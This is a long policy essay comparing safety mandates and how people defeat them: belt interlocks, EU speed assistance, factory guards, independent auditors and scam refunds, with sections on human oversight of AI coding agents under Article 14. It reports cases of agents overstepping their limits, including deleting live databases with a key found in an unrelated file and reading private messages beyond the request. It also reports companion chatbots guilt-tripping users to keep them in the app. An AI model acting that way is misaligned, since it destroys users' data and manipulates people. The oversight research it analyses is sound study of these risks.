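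In the rental-car trial, the buzzer seemed nearly as effective as the interlock. But it made almost no difference in privately owned cars, where the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found belt use of 18 percent with the buzzer and 16 percent without. Few people bother to disable a safeguard in a car they will soon return, so a rental fleet shows how people respond to a safeguard they leave alone.

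The rental study also failed to show how much people would dislike the interlock. Only 94 renters drove with it, and fewer than 10 percent of them objected to it. Nearly all renters in the study were men, and most were travelling on business. Interviewers had walked renters to their cars and explained the system, whereas 43 percent of the owners whom Westefeld and Phillips interviewed had received no particular instruction.

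Nearly a third of the renters said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own, and that finding did hold up, as a third of owners later reported that their interlock had been defeated. NHTSA had this warning from the renters in April 1973, four months before the requirement took effect. That was too late for a long trial with families who would have to live with the interlock.

The same bias makes the later Phoenix result more convincing. Renters rarely tamper with reminders, so testing on them should make any reminder look more effective, yet the short chime still had no effect.

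### Police, fines and better belts

Seat belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to 75 percent in 2002, mainly because states passed belt laws and police enforced them. In 1984 the federal government ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but said it might drop the order if states covering two thirds of the population required people to wear belts by 1989, so carmakers lobbied hard for belt laws. The states missed the deadline and the order stood, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans.

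Enforcement seems to have mattered as much as the laws. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69 percent in the others, nearly all of which let police ticket only drivers they had stopped for something else. Use was also about 6 percentage points higher where fines and court costs totaled at least 30 dollars. Strict states may differ from lenient ones in other ways, but a North Carolina study also found that injuries fell more when police wrote tickets than when they gave warnings. Belts had also become more comfortable and easier to use.

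Once most people wore belts, a strong reminder annoyed far fewer of them. In 1973 it would have interrupted about six drivers in seven. By 2022, 91.6 percent of people in front seats wore belts, so it interrupted about one in 12. Ford had introduced a chime that repeats for up to five minutes, and an Oklahoma study found 7 percent higher belt use in cars that had it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) notes that the vast majority of new vehicles already have front-seat alerts lasting at least 90 seconds, more than ten times the maximum Congress set in 1974.

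The 2025 rule goes further by requiring a chime that sounds for at least 30 seconds at the start of a trip and keeps sounding whenever the car is moving at 10 kilometres an hour or more with an unbelted person in front. It also requires a warning for rear seats. NHTSA expects the rule to save about 50 lives a year. It was due to apply to front seats from September 2026 and rear seats from September 2027, but an interim rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Until then, the legal minimum is a four-second sound and a 60-second light, for the driver only. Carmakers had argued that validating new software on one model typically takes 24 to 36 months.

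Interlocks might work better today than in 1974, at least for the few people who still refuse to wear a belt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested a gearshift interlock with 32 drivers recently ticketed for not wearing a belt and concluded that such a device could raise belt use, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

### A safeguard that comes back every morning

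The European Union chose a gentler compromise for speeding, which endangers people outside the car more than an unfastened belt does. Since July 2024 every new car must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from signs or maps and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The driver can switch it off, but it must come back on the next time the car starts. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) explains that carmakers can choose the signal, such as a sound, a vibration or resistance in the accelerator pedal, and that the driver can always override it.

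Owners could defeat the interlock permanently, but drivers who dislike speed assistance have to switch it off on every trip. Those who mind it only a little will often leave it on, and those who switched it off because of confusing roadworks get it back on their next trip. Drivers who hate it can lawfully switch it off in a few seconds, so they have less reason to tamper with the car or complain to a politician.

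Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 drivers and found that 54 percent had turned off at least one assistance feature. They were most likely to disable speed assistance, followed by lane-keeping at 42 percent. However, ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that among more than 500 German truck drivers, 56 percent turned off lane-keeping and only 16 percent turned off speed assistance. These surveys don't count trips, so the same figure may include drivers who switched a feature off once and drivers who do so every morning, which is the habit the reset is meant to discourage.

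Drivers are also more likely to leave a system on if they find it useful. In a survey of more than 13,000 people, mostly in Germany and Austria, MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025) found that 30.7 percent switched off lane-keeping, which the EU requires. Only 12.8 percent switched off adaptive cruise control, which the EU doesn't require but which spares the driver work. The type of signal also makes a large difference. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that drivers in the United States had left visual speed alerts on in 70 percent of cars and audible ones in 14 percent.

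Many complaints about speed assistance are justified, because it is often wrong. The EU approves systems based on the share of the distance over which they show the right limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British body that assesses vehicles for insurers. The worst car was right over 91.3 percent of the distance, but at only 74.3 percent of the points where the limit changed. Even the best got about one change in ten wrong. All three displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 miles an hour.

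Both figures can be true. Suppose the speed limit changes 40 times in a 100-kilometre drive, and the system gets ten of those changes wrong for 800 metres each. It is wrong for 8 kilometres in total, so it scores 92 percent by distance, but the driver remembers ten false readings in one trip.

Carmakers have less reason to fix these errors than they would if the approval test counted them. Euro NCAP, whose crash-safety ratings influence buyers, puts some pressure on them. It began taking driver-friendliness into account in January 2026, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC, which campaigns for road safety, accuses Tesla of working against the speed rules and asks European governments to reject two speed-related functions in the company's driving-assistance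 system. Regulators may read the rules differently.

Public support is stronger than the switch-off rates suggest. Brake, a British road-safety charity, reports that two thirds of drivers want speed assistance and similar systems to be mandatory, while 35 percent have switched off a safety feature. Some drivers presumably belong to both groups and want the systems mainly for other drivers.

The European Commission is reportedly considering a new generation of speed assistance that could reduce engine power (Petrík, 2026, *Pípanie bola len predohra*). That would bring the rule closer to the interlock. Drivers can ignore a beep that follows a misread sign, but they would complain much more angrily if the car lost power for the same reason.

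### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. The Article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Another Article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

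The duty covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in regulated products such as medical devices is also included. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but a coding agent that cleans up a web server is not on the list, even if it can delete the work of a few thousand students.

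No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the uses on the list from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 14 will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to set out how providers can comply.

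### Would a prompt that gets 97 percent approval comply?

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. If a high-risk system relied on a similar prompt for human oversight, the approval rate alone wouldn't determine whether that was lawful. If 20 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a careful overseer might refuse all 20 along with ten harmless ones, and so approve 97 percent. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would usually catch at most one dangerous request.

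A planted test can distinguish between these two people. In Anthropic's test, 13.6 percent of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If a provider of a high-risk system got a similar result, it would be hard to call the oversight effective. The prompt would let people refuse, but under Article 14 they should also be able to understand what they are refusing, and the consequences of a command are often unclear from the command alone.

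The provider's best reply is that the Article concerns what the design enables people to do, so an overseer who had clear information, enough time and a working "deny" button but clicked "approve" anyway was able to oversee the system. That argument has some force when one employee is careless, but much less when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, because the provider then knows the design doesn't work with ordinary people. A prompt alone therefore probably wouldn't be enough, although no court has decided the point.

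Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A provider could have people supervise several agents and step in when necessary, if they can notice problems in time. An automatic reviewer could sort the requests first and pass on the few that need a person's judgement, but it can't replace the human overseer, even if it catches far more problems. A provider that read the Article as a demand for more approval prompts would probably make oversight worse.

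### Reminders that a chatbot is not a person

New York and California have passed laws requiring companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to act as a friend or partner, to remind users that they are machines. According to Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (2026), New York requires a notice at least once every three hours saying that the companion is a machine and "is unable to feel human emotion". California's law, passed in October 2025, requires a recurring reminder only for minors, and it must also tell them to take a break. Both users and vendors may prefer to do without the reminder because it interrupts the illusion that vendors are selling to users who enjoy it.

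Higley interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher who had written a commentary on such laws with Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher. Campos-Castillo said there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent people from becoming attached. Several studies show that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human. They may even confide in it because it is a machine and won't mock them or gossip at school. Confiding tends to deepen attachment.

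Reminders could also hurt users. Some take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't real, so a notice may make them feel lonelier. Campos-Castillo's gravest worry is that a vulnerable person might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. These are reasons for caution, but they come from research on related questions, and no experiment has directly shown that legally required reminders help or harm users.

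In the nearest experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people were assigned to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, as summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Those who thought of the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder might weaken those effects if it made the chatbot seem less human, but the trial didn't test one, and the reported effects may not have been harmful.

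The three-hour interval also misses many users, such as those who chat for an hour every evening. The vendor can still keep other features that hold people's attention. The same summary describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These messages kept people in the app longer. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* notes that many companion bills require notices, but most place few limits on such designs except to protect minors.

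A company could test reminders by showing them to a random half of its adult users in a state that doesn't require them. It would need to track users' distress and loneliness for months, because a drop in time spent chatting wouldn't show whether they were better off. It would also need to have help available for anyone in crisis.

### Why some mandates last

| Mandate | Whom it interrupts | Measured effect | What became of it |
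|---|---|---|---|
| **Belt interlock** | At first, most drivers | Belt use at least doubled, then fell | Congress banned it after about a year |
| **Short belt chime** | Unbelted drivers, for seconds | None | Still close to the US minimum |
| **State belt laws** | Unbelted people whom police stop | Large, especially with enforcement | In force in 49 states by 2004 |
| **EU speed assistance** | Speeding drivers, and others when it is wrong | Switch-off surveys only | In force since 2024 |
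| **Chatbot reminders** | People in long conversations | No direct test | In force in New York and California |

The short chime lasted for half a century because it required so little of anyone. A mandate's survival is therefore poor evidence that it works. The chatbot reminders could survive in the same way, since they cost vendors almost nothing and let legislators say they have acted.

Public support in advance helps less than one might expect. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection two to one over policies that forced people to wear belts, including fines and interlocks. Belt laws succeeded anyway. States adopted them one at a time, with carmakers lobbying for them, and people who disobeyed could still drive their cars. The interlock arrived in nearly every new car at once, and when it malfunctioned, the car would not start.

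A better field trial could have revealed much of this. It would have put the interlock in people's own cars for at least a year and recorded breakdowns and defeated devices as well as seat belt use. An equivalent trial for an AI agent would have people use it on their own projects, under their own deadlines, for long enough that the novelty wears off.

Belt laws also had the advantage of regulating a result. The interlock rule required a device, so an owner who defeated the device defeated the whole safeguard. A belt law requires a belt across a person's chest, which a police officer can see from the road. Liability for accidents also regulates a result, but it applies only after the harm. Regulators still have to choose the right result, as the EU's distance test for speed assistance shows, and check it themselves, as NHTSA did when it tested Tesla's driver-monitoring recall.

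The standards for Article 14 could require only an approval button, in which case a provider could comply even if its overseers caught as little as Anthropic's testers did. If the standards instead required overseers to catch, say, four in five planted errors, that provider would fail and have to find a design that works. Someone other than the provider would then have to choose the errors and keep changing them. Claude Code's automatic reviewer would pass such a test on the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment but fail it on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks.

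## How can a safeguard be designed so that people leave it alone?

A provider whose overseers missed most planted errors would need a safeguard that people don't defeat. Designers of factory machinery have studied this problem the longest. Factory workers mostly defeat guards that slow a job down or make it impossible, so designers have to find out which jobs their guards interfere with. For a coding agent, the same approach would remove most confirmations and make the rest worth reading, but researchers have tested only parts of this approach on agents.

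### A third of the guards

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, asked how often workers in German metalworking firms disable protective devices, such as the switch that stops a lathe when someone opens its door. Accident insurers had seen serious injuries on machines with disabled guards, but their statistics didn't record disabling as a cause. The 940 people who filled in a general questionnaire estimated, on average, that workers had defeated just under 37 percent of protective devices. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, split this into 14 percent defeated permanently and 23 percent defeated some of the time.

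The report's figures are estimates, because a full count of the devices would have meant visiting about 133,000 firms, according to its German text, available from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. About 65 percent of the answers came from inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from other people on training courses. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. They know their machines best, but they may prefer to think well of their own plant.

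When respondents gave reasons in their own words, 43 percent of the answers were about time, such as working faster or being under pressure to produce more. Inspectors also examined 202 defeated guards they came across on visits. These cases probably include too many defeats that are easy to see and too few that are hidden in software. Lüken and colleagues report that a poor view of the work was another major reason, and that workers could not use some machines' special modes without defeating a guard. Operators rated the added danger lower than inspectors did.

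Many of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. DGUV noted that some suppliers had described how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, run from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, and on 39.6 percent in wood and metal firms. We can't tell from the two surveys whether the problem shrank, because the first asked about devices and the second about machines. The second survey does show that the type of safeguard matters. About 45 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors, but only 15 percent said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone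 reaches through a beam. A light barrier doesn't block the view, and nobody has to open and close it.

### What does the worker gain?

The insurers' research institute developed a method for finding the guards that workers are likely to defeat. The method is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. DGUV's free web application, *MaSeM*, guides users through it. An assessor who knows the machine lists its modes of operation, its protective devices and every task that workers do inside the protected area. For each task in each mode, the assessor then determines whether the worker can do it with the device in place and, if so, what the worker would still gain by defeating the device, such as higher output or a better view.

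If a task is impossible with the safeguard in place, the manufacturer must improve the design. If the task is possible but defeating the safeguard would still help, the designer should look for a more practical one. If neither applies, the worker has no reason to defeat it.

Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, adapted the designers' method for use in factories. Their version lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, including some that a designer can't see, such as a manager who ignores defeated guards. Five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants, and the researchers revised it based on their comments. The results show why the assessor has to consider each task separately. In one plant, workers defeated the interlock on a conveyor's enclosure to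 clear jams but not to do the weekly cleaning.

Workers had defeated safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities, but this isn't a typical rate because the practitioners mostly chose activities where they expected trouble. The reported 82 percent satisfaction is the average share of "yes" answers that the four companies gave on a short questionnaire. The trial shows that safety staff can use the tool, but not that it predicts defeats, because the user enters whether workers already defeat the safeguard, and all 20 activities where they did received one of the top two risk ratings. The researchers also didn't return later to see whether fewer workers were defeating safeguards.

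### The same questions for a coding agent

The developer in the first section's example answers 100 confirmations a day at 10 seconds each. Suppose the confirmations are divided among four tasks as follows (these figures are also invented).

| Task | Prompts a day | What the developer gains by defeating them | A better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading files** | 60 | 10 minutes and fewer interruptions | No prompts inside the project, no access to secrets elsewhere |
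| **Running tests** | 30 | 5 minutes and quicker results | No prompts, but a sealed copy of the project |
| **Installing packages** | 8 | 80 seconds | Prompts only for packages not on an approved list |
| **Changing a live database** | 2 | 20 seconds | A prompt that shows the effects, and a way to undo them |

An agent also has modes of operation, and the table describes the one with a developer at the keyboard. If the agent works overnight, it can't do any of the four tasks with the prompts in place, because it stops at the first prompt and waits until morning. By the standard's logic, the vendor must then change the design. The changes in the table would be enough for the first three tasks, and the vendor could rule out the live database task when nobody is there.

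Reading files and running tests account for 90 percent of the time the developer could save, but both can be dangerous. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had found the key it used by reading an unrelated file, and a test can run any code. The method measures only the temptation to defeat a safeguard, so the designer has to assess the danger separately. In these two rows, a fixed limit on what the agent can reach replaces the prompt.

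With only ten prompts left, each can take longer. The fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested took about 33 seconds to answer. Answering ten would take five and a half minutes of time worth $5.53, compared with $16.67 for the original hundred. With no safeguard, the user and vendor would together lose $12.50 a day. If the vendor lost no customers over the ten prompts and they covered every dangerous action, the user and vendor would want to keep them as long as users caught more than 44 percent of those actions. Hossain's volunteers caught about 76 percent with that prompt, though they saw dangerous actions far more often than developers do.

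### Less motive or more effort

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, distinguishes two kinds of measures against defeating a safeguard. Preventive measures remove the reason to defeat it, for example by giving the machine a safe mode for setting up. Obstructive measures make it harder to defeat. Makers of door switches, for example, supply screws that can't easily be undone, but machine makers usually don't use them.

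Making a guard harder to disable doesn't work well unless people also have less reason to disable it, and vice versa. Workers will sooner or later disable a guard that holds up production, however hard its screws are to remove, and somebody may disable a guard for a very small gain if doing so takes no effort. The measures available for agents can also be divided into those that reduce the reason to defeat a safeguard and those that make it harder to defeat.

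| Measure | The user's motive to defeat the safeguard | The effort of defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer prompts, for irreversible actions** | Lower | Unchanged |
| **Approval of a whole plan** | Lower | Unchanged |
| **Undo** | Lower, if it replaces a prompt | Depends on who can switch it off |
| **Isolated workspace** | Lower, unless it blocks needed access | Higher |
| **Prompts that show effects** | Mixed: more useful, but slower to read | Unchanged |
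| **Protection that returns at each start** | Unchanged | Higher |
| **Visible record when it is off** | Unchanged | Unchanged, but others may ask why |

### How many requests can one person judge?

Cutting prompts clearly reduces friction. Whether it also helps people catch more depends on how they tire and on which prompts remain. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a program that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. The chance *r* that this reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of requests reviewed so far, and on the reviewer's capacity *C*:

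*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, loses 2 percentage points with each further request and levels off at 20 percent after 65. Danger can therefore get through in two ways. The program may let a dangerous action run without asking, or it may ask so often that a tired reviewer approves one. Let *D* be the number of dangerous actions and *a* the number that the program lets through itself. The share that gets through is

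[*a* + Σ(1 − *r*(*n*))] / *D*

where the sum covers the dangerous actions sent to the reviewer. Sending more requests lowers *a* but raises the sum.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

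In all three cases, the safest program sends fewer than three quarters of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. The simulation also uses only 125 actions, two thirds of which count as dangerous, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the percentages.

The same formula gives a more useful rule when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one of 100 requests is dangerous and could be anywhere in the queue. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 catches it about 56 percent of the time. If the program sends only the 25 it considers riskiest, the reviewer doesn't tire and catches the dangerous request whenever it is among them. The shorter queue is safer only if the program puts the dangerous request in the top 25 more than about 56 percent of the time. A vendor that cuts prompts without a good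 way of ranking them could make its product less safe.

Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, as in the model. But even early on they refused only about 17 percent, while the formula starts from perfect performance. Yan's experiment also suggests that a short queue isn't enough. For one group, an AI model sorted the 18 actions in advance and sent participants only ten, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. These participants approved 46 percent of the seven, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on all 18. This shows that people with few prompts and fresh attention can still approve things they never asked for, though it doesn't test the fatigue curve, because a session of about 11 minutes probably tired nobody.

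### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule such as "Never read my private messages" could spare users from deciding later, when they may be tired. However, the 35 people in Yan's study who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action (uncertainty range 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

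The rules did little because most of them were "ask" rules, which leave each decision until the action comes up. Only 16 of the 140 were "never" rules. Private information is the clearest case. Every action involving it in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any useful work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one. Participants couldn't know in advance that all of these actions would be overreach, so "ask" may have seemed the careful choice.

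When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people who saw the prompt approved, compared with 12 of the 34 who had to decide on every action. The people most worried about privacy had presumably set "never" and saw no prompt, leaving a more permissive group to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the "never" rules, the rule-writers blocked the agent from reading the messages in 46 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for those who decided on every action.

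The rule-writers weren't reliably faster once Yan counted the time they spent setting rules. They also felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a vendor that relied on satisfaction scores wouldn't notice that its permission settings protected people less.

Yan suggests showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and offering narrower rules based on what they do. Someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those automatically and still get a prompt for new recipients. Both ideas are untested. Narrow rules would take more effort to write, and learning them from a tired user's clicks carries the risk that Salerno and colleagues described.

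A rule also needs something to enforce it. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories by their descriptions, so that a rule about deleting covers every tool that deletes. In a simulation of a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the forbidden category. Many products instead rely on the agent to follow instructions that users write in ordinary language, which Wang and colleagues call no better than asking the agent "to promise to behave".

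### Research systems and real products

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for better permission systems, published between 2024 and 2026, and found three common aims: little work for the user, rules with an exact meaning, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. About half of the systems pursued each aim, but none achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

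The commercial agents tested did better on changing permissions, but they mostly gave users a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users couldn't inspect or control. Some research systems save a user's decision as an exact rule and apply it with ordinary software, which an attacker can't persuade. This may be the most practical idea in the research, but Yan's participants showed that it still depends on users making decisions worth saving.

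Wang and colleagues found that of 21 products in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 accepted written rules. None used the methods from 13 research papers on labelling data by trustworthiness or automatically checking each action against the user's request. The researchers conclude that vendors have learned from experience that they need human judgement. That is possible, but vendors may also use approval prompts because they are cheap to build and make the user responsible for the outcome. Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, which weakens the researchers' argument.

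### Plans, undo and special modes

Approving a plan requires the user's attention once, before the work starts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they catch dangerous steps in a plan.

Grigorev's agent announced its destroy command, and he agreed without realising what it would affect. A useful plan would therefore name the servers and data it affects, and the software would stop the agent if it went beyond them. The software could also ask for facts that only the user knows, such as whose files the agent may delete. Supplying these facts stopped the overreach in Yang and colleagues' tests.

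Users have even less reason to defeat an undo feature, because it requires nothing from them until they need it. A delay before permanent deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, suits accidents that users notice at once, as they did in many of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Undo can't retrieve a leaked password or a message that someone has already read, so the few remaining prompts should cover irreversible actions like these.

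An isolated workspace also removes the need for many prompts, but only if its limits match the work. The products Wang and colleagues reviewed ranged from Aider, which had no such limits, to Codex, which ran in a container cut off from the network. Aider's approach doesn't get in users' way but gives them little protection, while Codex's protects them well until a task needs the network. Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, which the researchers trace to a workspace whose settings let the agent change live data during development work.

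For tasks that don't fit the normal limits, a factory machine can have a setup mode in which the guard is open but the machine moves slowly, and only while the worker holds down a button. DGUV warns that without a suitable mode, operators will inevitably set up the machine with its safeguards defeated. A coding agent could similarly have a maintenance mode that backs up one named database and then opens it for half an hour. Today, a developer whose task doesn't fit the limits may find that the quickest way to finish it is bypass mode, which also removes the limits on everything else.

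Prompts that show a command's effects help for a similar reason. Factory workers defeat guards that block their view of the work, and a prompt that shows only the command also hides what the user needs to see. Before a deletion, the prompt could show how many records will disappear, who uses them and the date of their last backup. Wu and colleagues' method, which first runs the command in a sealed copy, could supply some of these facts. But they tested it with an AI reviewer, and people might skim the longer report too.

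### Protections that return, and records that stay

DGUV points out that someone who disables a guard for a rare task may never put it back. In the 2020–2022 survey, respondents estimated that safeguards were permanently disabled on 10 percent of machines and temporarily disabled on another 17 percent. Permanent defeats are especially dangerous because people who had no part in them may not know about them.

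If a protection turns back on at each start, as European speed assistance does, switching it off is only temporary. For an agent, bypass mode could end with the session, or as soon as the agent gains access to a new system. This would protect a developer who turned it on for a toy project and forgot. But the reset doesn't remove the reason for switching the protection off, so a developer who needs the same exception every day will switch it off every day without thinking, or automate the step. If many users do that, the designer should go back to the list of tasks and find out what the protection stops them from doing.

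A visible record also doesn't remove the motive to defeat a safeguard, but it lets other people see what the user has done. In the German survey, 72 percent of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards" as a good way to prevent defeat, more than any other measure. The category includes control systems that detect a disabled guard, but also cameras that can tell a person from a machine. The figure reflects professional opinion rather than a measured effect. Haghighi and colleagues also suggest alarms that go off when someone bypasses a safeguard.

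When an agent makes a change in bypass mode, it could mark that change in the project's shared history, where colleagues would see the mark during review. This takes none of the developer's time and needs no judgement from an AI model. Nobody appears to have tested whether such marks change what developers do. The German survey gives some reason for doubt, since 51 percent of respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Those superiors already had the information that a mark would provide.

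## Who can be given a reason to defend the safeguard?

A superior who knows that a safeguard has been defeated may leave it that way, because restoring it would slow production without benefiting the superior. Information about a safeguard helps only if it reaches someone who gains when the safeguard works. If nobody inside the vendor has a reason to defend the safeguard, someone outside has to do it, or the vendor's own incentives have to change. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

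### Auditors the factory doesn't pay

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Normally the factory picks and pays the firm, so it can look for a lenient one, as drivers do with inspection stations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

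The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
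4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, and found that the old audits were very unreliable. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

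The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the particle limit, so some false reporting continued.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. That fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extreme readings at plants in the old system account for part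 of the effect. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The parts also depend on each other. A fixed fee achieves little if the factory can still dismiss a strict auditor, and random assignment achieves little without checks for bribes or invented readings.

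In a similar system for AI agents, a public body would assign an auditor to each vendor and pay the auditors from a levy on all vendors. The auditor would plant dangerous commands and measure what share were caught, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Vendors might prepare for the tests, much as a plant in Gujarat could run its filters on the day of an audit because the auditor had arranged the visit in advance.

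The system would also need someone to act on the results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, so plants had a reason to avoid a bad report. Even so, about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, under either system. An agent vendor that faced no penalty could ignore a low score.

### Making banks pay for scams

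Britain has tried to make failed safeguards more expensive for the companies that run them. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their builder. Banks can warn the customer or hold the payment, but most payments are genuine and most customers want them to go through at once. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of such scams within the UK, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

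The refund covers up to £85,000 per claim. Firms can deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse customers who were careless, unless those customers were vulnerable. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

The receiving firm is most like an AI vendor whose product harms strangers. The firm's customer is the criminal, or someone whose account the criminal uses, and the victim often banks elsewhere. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid victims nothing. In the first section's formula, the rule raised *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the people who control the safeguard.

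Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams was about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Firms with the worst figures have the most room to improve, so some of this contrast might have appeared without the rule. But interviews suggest that the rule contributed. One firm said that its new exposure led the chief executive to review its fraud controls, after which it added payment holds, clearer warnings and better monitoring of incoming money.

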